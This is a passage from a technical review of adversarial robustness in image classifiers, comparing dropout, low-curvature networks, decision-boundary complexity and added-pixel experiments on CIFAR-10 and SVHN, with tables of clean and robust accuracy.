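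Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting. The clean gap below is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and training | Dropout | Clean accuracy | Clean gap | Robust accuracy | Local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial | No | 91.68% | 5.11 | 54.17% | 16.5 |
| | Yes | 93.05% | −0.14 | 57.90% | 11.7 |
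| SVHN, TRADES | No | 91.83% | 5.35 | 58.12% | 5.2 |
| | Yes | 93.46% | 0.45 | 63.24% | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | No | 83.51% | 16.33 | 43.51% | 26.2 |
| | Yes | 85.20% | 14.51 | 43.07% | 31.6 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | No | 84.46% | 14.47 | 48.58% | 13.1 |
| | Yes | 84.69% | 11.91 | 52.32% | 8.1 |

On SVHN, dropout closed the adversarially trained network's gap between training and test accuracy on clean images, but the network was still 2.8 points less accurate than a standard network without dropout, which reached 95.85%. Because the gap was closed, this remaining loss must come from lower accuracy on the training images. On CIFAR-10, dropout recovered 1.7 of the 10.3 points of clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. The paper's text says that dropout made the networks smoother under every training method, but the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network became less smooth and slightly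 less robust.

Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, suggest one reason why robust networks generalize worse. In their hypothetical example, 60% of a class's images show two useful features, 20% show only the first, and 20% show only the second. A standard network that has learned the first feature gains by learning the second, because it can then classify the images that show only that one. Under attack, learning the second feature can lower the network's accuracy, because a newly learned feature is still easy to attack.

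In Zhou and Pei's numerical example, learning the second feature raises the attacked network's probability for the correct class from 0 to 0.20 on images that show only that feature, but lowers it from 0.52 to 0.21 on images that show both. Weighted by each type's share of the images, the average probability falls by about 0.15, so adversarial training does not favour learning the feature. Without it, the network would have to memorise the training images that show only the second feature and would misclassify new ones, producing a train–test gap. The example depends on numbers chosen for illustration, but it shows how robust training could discard a feature that more training would have made robust. In Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, by contrast, no amount of training makes the weak features robust.

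### Existence does not mean a network can learn it

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured separation in datasets, but their theorem requires it in the underlying distribution. They argue that nearly identical images from different classes must be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

A rough calculation suggests that the test for separation can't establish whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Suppose we draw 50,000 points from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, using the same numbers as above. The difference between two points from opposite classes in each weak feature is random, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the largest of 10,000 such differences is usually above 5. Even the closest of the roughly 600 million opposite pairs would be about 4 apart, or about 70 times the attack radius of 0.06. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance is only about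 7 times the attack radius. The sample would easily pass Yang and colleagues' test, yet the theorem rules out any classifier that is both accurate and robust on new points.

The distance-based classifier f would be perfectly accurate and robust on those 50,000 points. It would fail on new points, because a new point is about as far from the sampled points of its own class as from those of the other class. The same can happen with images. A CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 from every training image of another class, but it may be even farther from those of its own class.

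Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a ReLU network with a number of weights roughly proportional to Nd can robustly classify all of N separated training points with d features each. For CIFAR-10, Nd is about 150 million. The result is consistent with the high robust accuracy that networks reach on training images.

Robustness on new points can require far more. Li and colleagues showed that a network can be robust on the whole of two separated classes if its number of weights is about

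(1 / (r − ε))^d

where 2r is the separation and ε is the attack radius, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures, this is about 13 to the power 3,072. That many weights are sufficient but perhaps not necessary. However, Li and colleagues also proved that exponential size can't be avoided in general. For some separated distributions, low robust test error requires a network whose size grows exponentially with d, even if a flat boundary separates the classes and the attack radius is tiny.

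If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the required size grows exponentially with k rather than d. If k is about 10, as estimated earlier for natural images of one class, the requirement would be much less severe.

Li and colleagues conjecture that low robust test accuracy stems from the limits of practical networks, whereas Yang and colleagues blame the training algorithms. The lower bounds that Li and colleagues prove are for the worst case, and nobody has shown that photographs are among the hard distributions. The bounds also concern robust accuracy, so they don't directly explain errors on clean images. But they do undermine the argument that better training will find a robust and accurate classifier because one exists.

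### Networks built to have low curvature

A more direct way to test whether flatness costs accuracy is to build flatness into a network and see whether accuracy falls. Srinivas and colleagues did this in their 2022 work on low-curvature networks, without using adversarial examples. They started from a bound on the normalized curvature of a chain of layers. For functions of one variable, it is at most the sum of the layers' own curvatures, each multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. To keep the total low, they limited the slopes of the linear layers and used an activation function with an adjustable bend:

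s(x) = (1/β) · log( (1 + exp(βx)) / 2 )

For large β, this activation function is close to ReLU, and as β approaches zero it becomes the straight line x/2. Training penalises β and the remaining slopes. The penalty depends only on the weights, so it limits curvature everywhere, not just at the training images.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, averaged over two runs, with robust accuracy under PGD.

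| Training | Gradient norm | Normalized curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust, ℓ2 0.1 | Robust, ℓ2 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.42% | 37.55% | 16.11% |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.30% | 39.72% | 17.66% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.20% | 61.06% | 38.09% |
| Low-curvature with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.29% | 63.36% | 42.70% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 76.96% | 64.70% | 44.98% |

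The low-curvature network had almost the same normalized curvature as the adversarially trained one, but it was barely more robust than the standard network. Its design lowered normalized curvature but left the gradient about as long as before, whereas CURE and the other penalties described earlier changed both together. Consistent with the curvature bound, lowering curvature made little difference while the gradient was this long. It helped more once a penalty had shortened the gradient, adding 2.3 points of robust accuracy at a radius of 0.1 and 4.6 points at 0.2. The larger gain at 0.2 fits a curvature term that grows with the square of the distance.

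The flattest network in the table lost only 0.13 points of clean accuracy, so low curvature does not itself make a network inaccurate. The network with both penalties was smooth, moderately robust and about as accurate as the standard one. But these radii are small. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by only 0.46 points, so all these networks are in the weak-robustness regime, where accuracy stays high. The results don't show whether flatness would still reduce accuracy so little at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 or an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

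### Flat near the data but more complex overall

Robustness at larger radii may require a boundary with more pieces. *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, 2022) shows when this happens.

Suppose an image lies at (0, 5) and its two nearest neighbours from another class are at (−12, 0) and (12, 0). The image is 13 from each neighbour, so by Yang and colleagues' argument a classifier can be robust up to a radius of 6.5. But the image is only 5 from the segment between the neighbours, so an attacker with a radius of 6 can push it across that segment to (0, −1). No straight boundary can keep (0, 5) and (0, −1) on one side and both neighbours on the other, so a boundary that is robust at this radius has to bend around the image.

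Kienitz and colleagues made the corresponding measurement in pixel space. For each training image, they found its nearest neighbours in every other class, taking as many from each class as the image has pixel values. They then computed the ℓ2 distance from the image to the convex hull of each class's neighbours, which is the set of all weighted averages of those neighbours. They argue that robust training needs a more complex boundary at radii above the smallest such distance in the dataset.

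| Dataset | Half the smallest ℓ2 distance between classes | Smallest distance to a convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |

For CIFAR-10, the threshold of 0.578 is slightly above the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so it doesn't follow that training at 0.5 needs a more complex boundary. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows perturbations with ℓ2 norms well above the threshold. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the convex hulls impose no limit below half the distance between classes, which may help explain why robustness reduces accuracy so little on MNIST.

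Kienitz and colleagues tested trained networks on 132 critical points in CIFAR-10. Each critical point is the point of a convex hull nearest to some image, and lies less than 1.375 from that image. They compared thirteen published robust models with models of the same architectures that they retrained in the standard way. In the four pairs they report in detail, the robust models gave the critical point the same class as its image in 79% to 94% of cases, and the standard models did so in 50% to 62%. They conclude that robust models learn more complex boundaries. This evidence is indirect, because they checked predictions at a few points and did not count the pieces of the boundary, but it fits their geometric argument.

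Paiton and colleagues, by contrast, found that the robust boundary is flatter near the images. The two-dimensional example shows how both findings can be true. The straight boundary with the widest margin runs halfway between the image and the segment, 2.5 from all three points. A V-shaped boundary, made of the two lines halfway between the image and each neighbour, is 6.5 from every point. It has two flat pieces instead of one, and they meet at a corner 16.9 from the image, so its curvature is zero at the points nearest the image. A standard boundary could instead have a simple overall shape but many small ripples close to the data.

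Training on the critical points can also lower clean accuracy. Most are heavily blurred pictures with no recognisable object, so training a network to give them a definite class amounts to adding wrong labels. Kienitz and colleagues created a larger set of such points, including those that are critical only for their own image, and added them to the CIFAR-10 training set, each with its image's label. Test accuracy fell, but training accuracy did not. This suggests that the distance between classes overstates how robust a network can be without losing accuracy.

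### Higher accuracy from added pixels

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised clean accuracy and looked for a loss of robustness. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting pixels with a fixed value between the original ones. Their main experiment spread each 32 × 32 image over a 160 × 160 grid, so 24 of every 25 pixels carried no information. The clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 with standard training rose from 90.47% to 95.63%.

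They then attacked the enlarged images with 20-step PGD at 8/255, letting the attack change every pixel. Accuracy was 0.00%, but it rose to 88.11% when they reset the added pixels to their fixed value after the attack. They conclude that the network gained accuracy by building sharp boundaries along the added dimensions.

Added dimensions could be fragile because training may leave their weights large. In a linear classifier, an input that is always zero has no effect on the training loss, so minimizing the loss does not shrink its weight. If every added pixel kept a weight as large as those of the original pixels, the ℓ2 norm of the weights would be 5 times larger and the ℓ1 norm 25 times larger. The boundary would then be 5 times closer in ℓ2 and 25 times closer in ℓ∞, with no change in clean accuracy. The added pixels are an extreme case of directions that lead off the surface of natural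 images. According to *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), Stutz and colleagues had earlier distinguished adversarial examples on that surface from those off it, and used the distinction to dispute the claim that accuracy and robustness conflict.

Bai and colleagues' results don't establish that the accuracy gain caused the fragility. The network without added pixels already had only 0.07% accuracy under PGD, so it had almost no robustness to lose. The attack also didn't account for the reset. An attacker who changed only the original pixels might succeed much more often, so the 88.11% may greatly overstate how robust the network is to changes in the picture itself.

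Their own variations on the experiment support this. When they enlarged the images by a factor of 2 instead of 5, clean accuracy was still 95.13%, but resetting the added pixels left accuracy under PGD at 0.01%. A network can therefore make almost the whole gain in clean accuracy even when its weakness isn't confined to the added pixels. The gain may also come simply from preserving more detail. The first layer of their network halves the resolution, which discards a lot of detail in a 32 × 32 image and much less in an enlarged one, and the ResNet-18 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reached 94.9% without any added pixels.

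Ordinary increases in resolution also make attacks less visible, but they don't necessarily bring the boundary closer. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial examples become easier to craft as images get larger. On one of its datasets, the mean squared change per pixel value fell about 15-fold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels a side, but the number of pixels grew 39-fold, so the ℓ2 length of the perturbation increased by about 60%.
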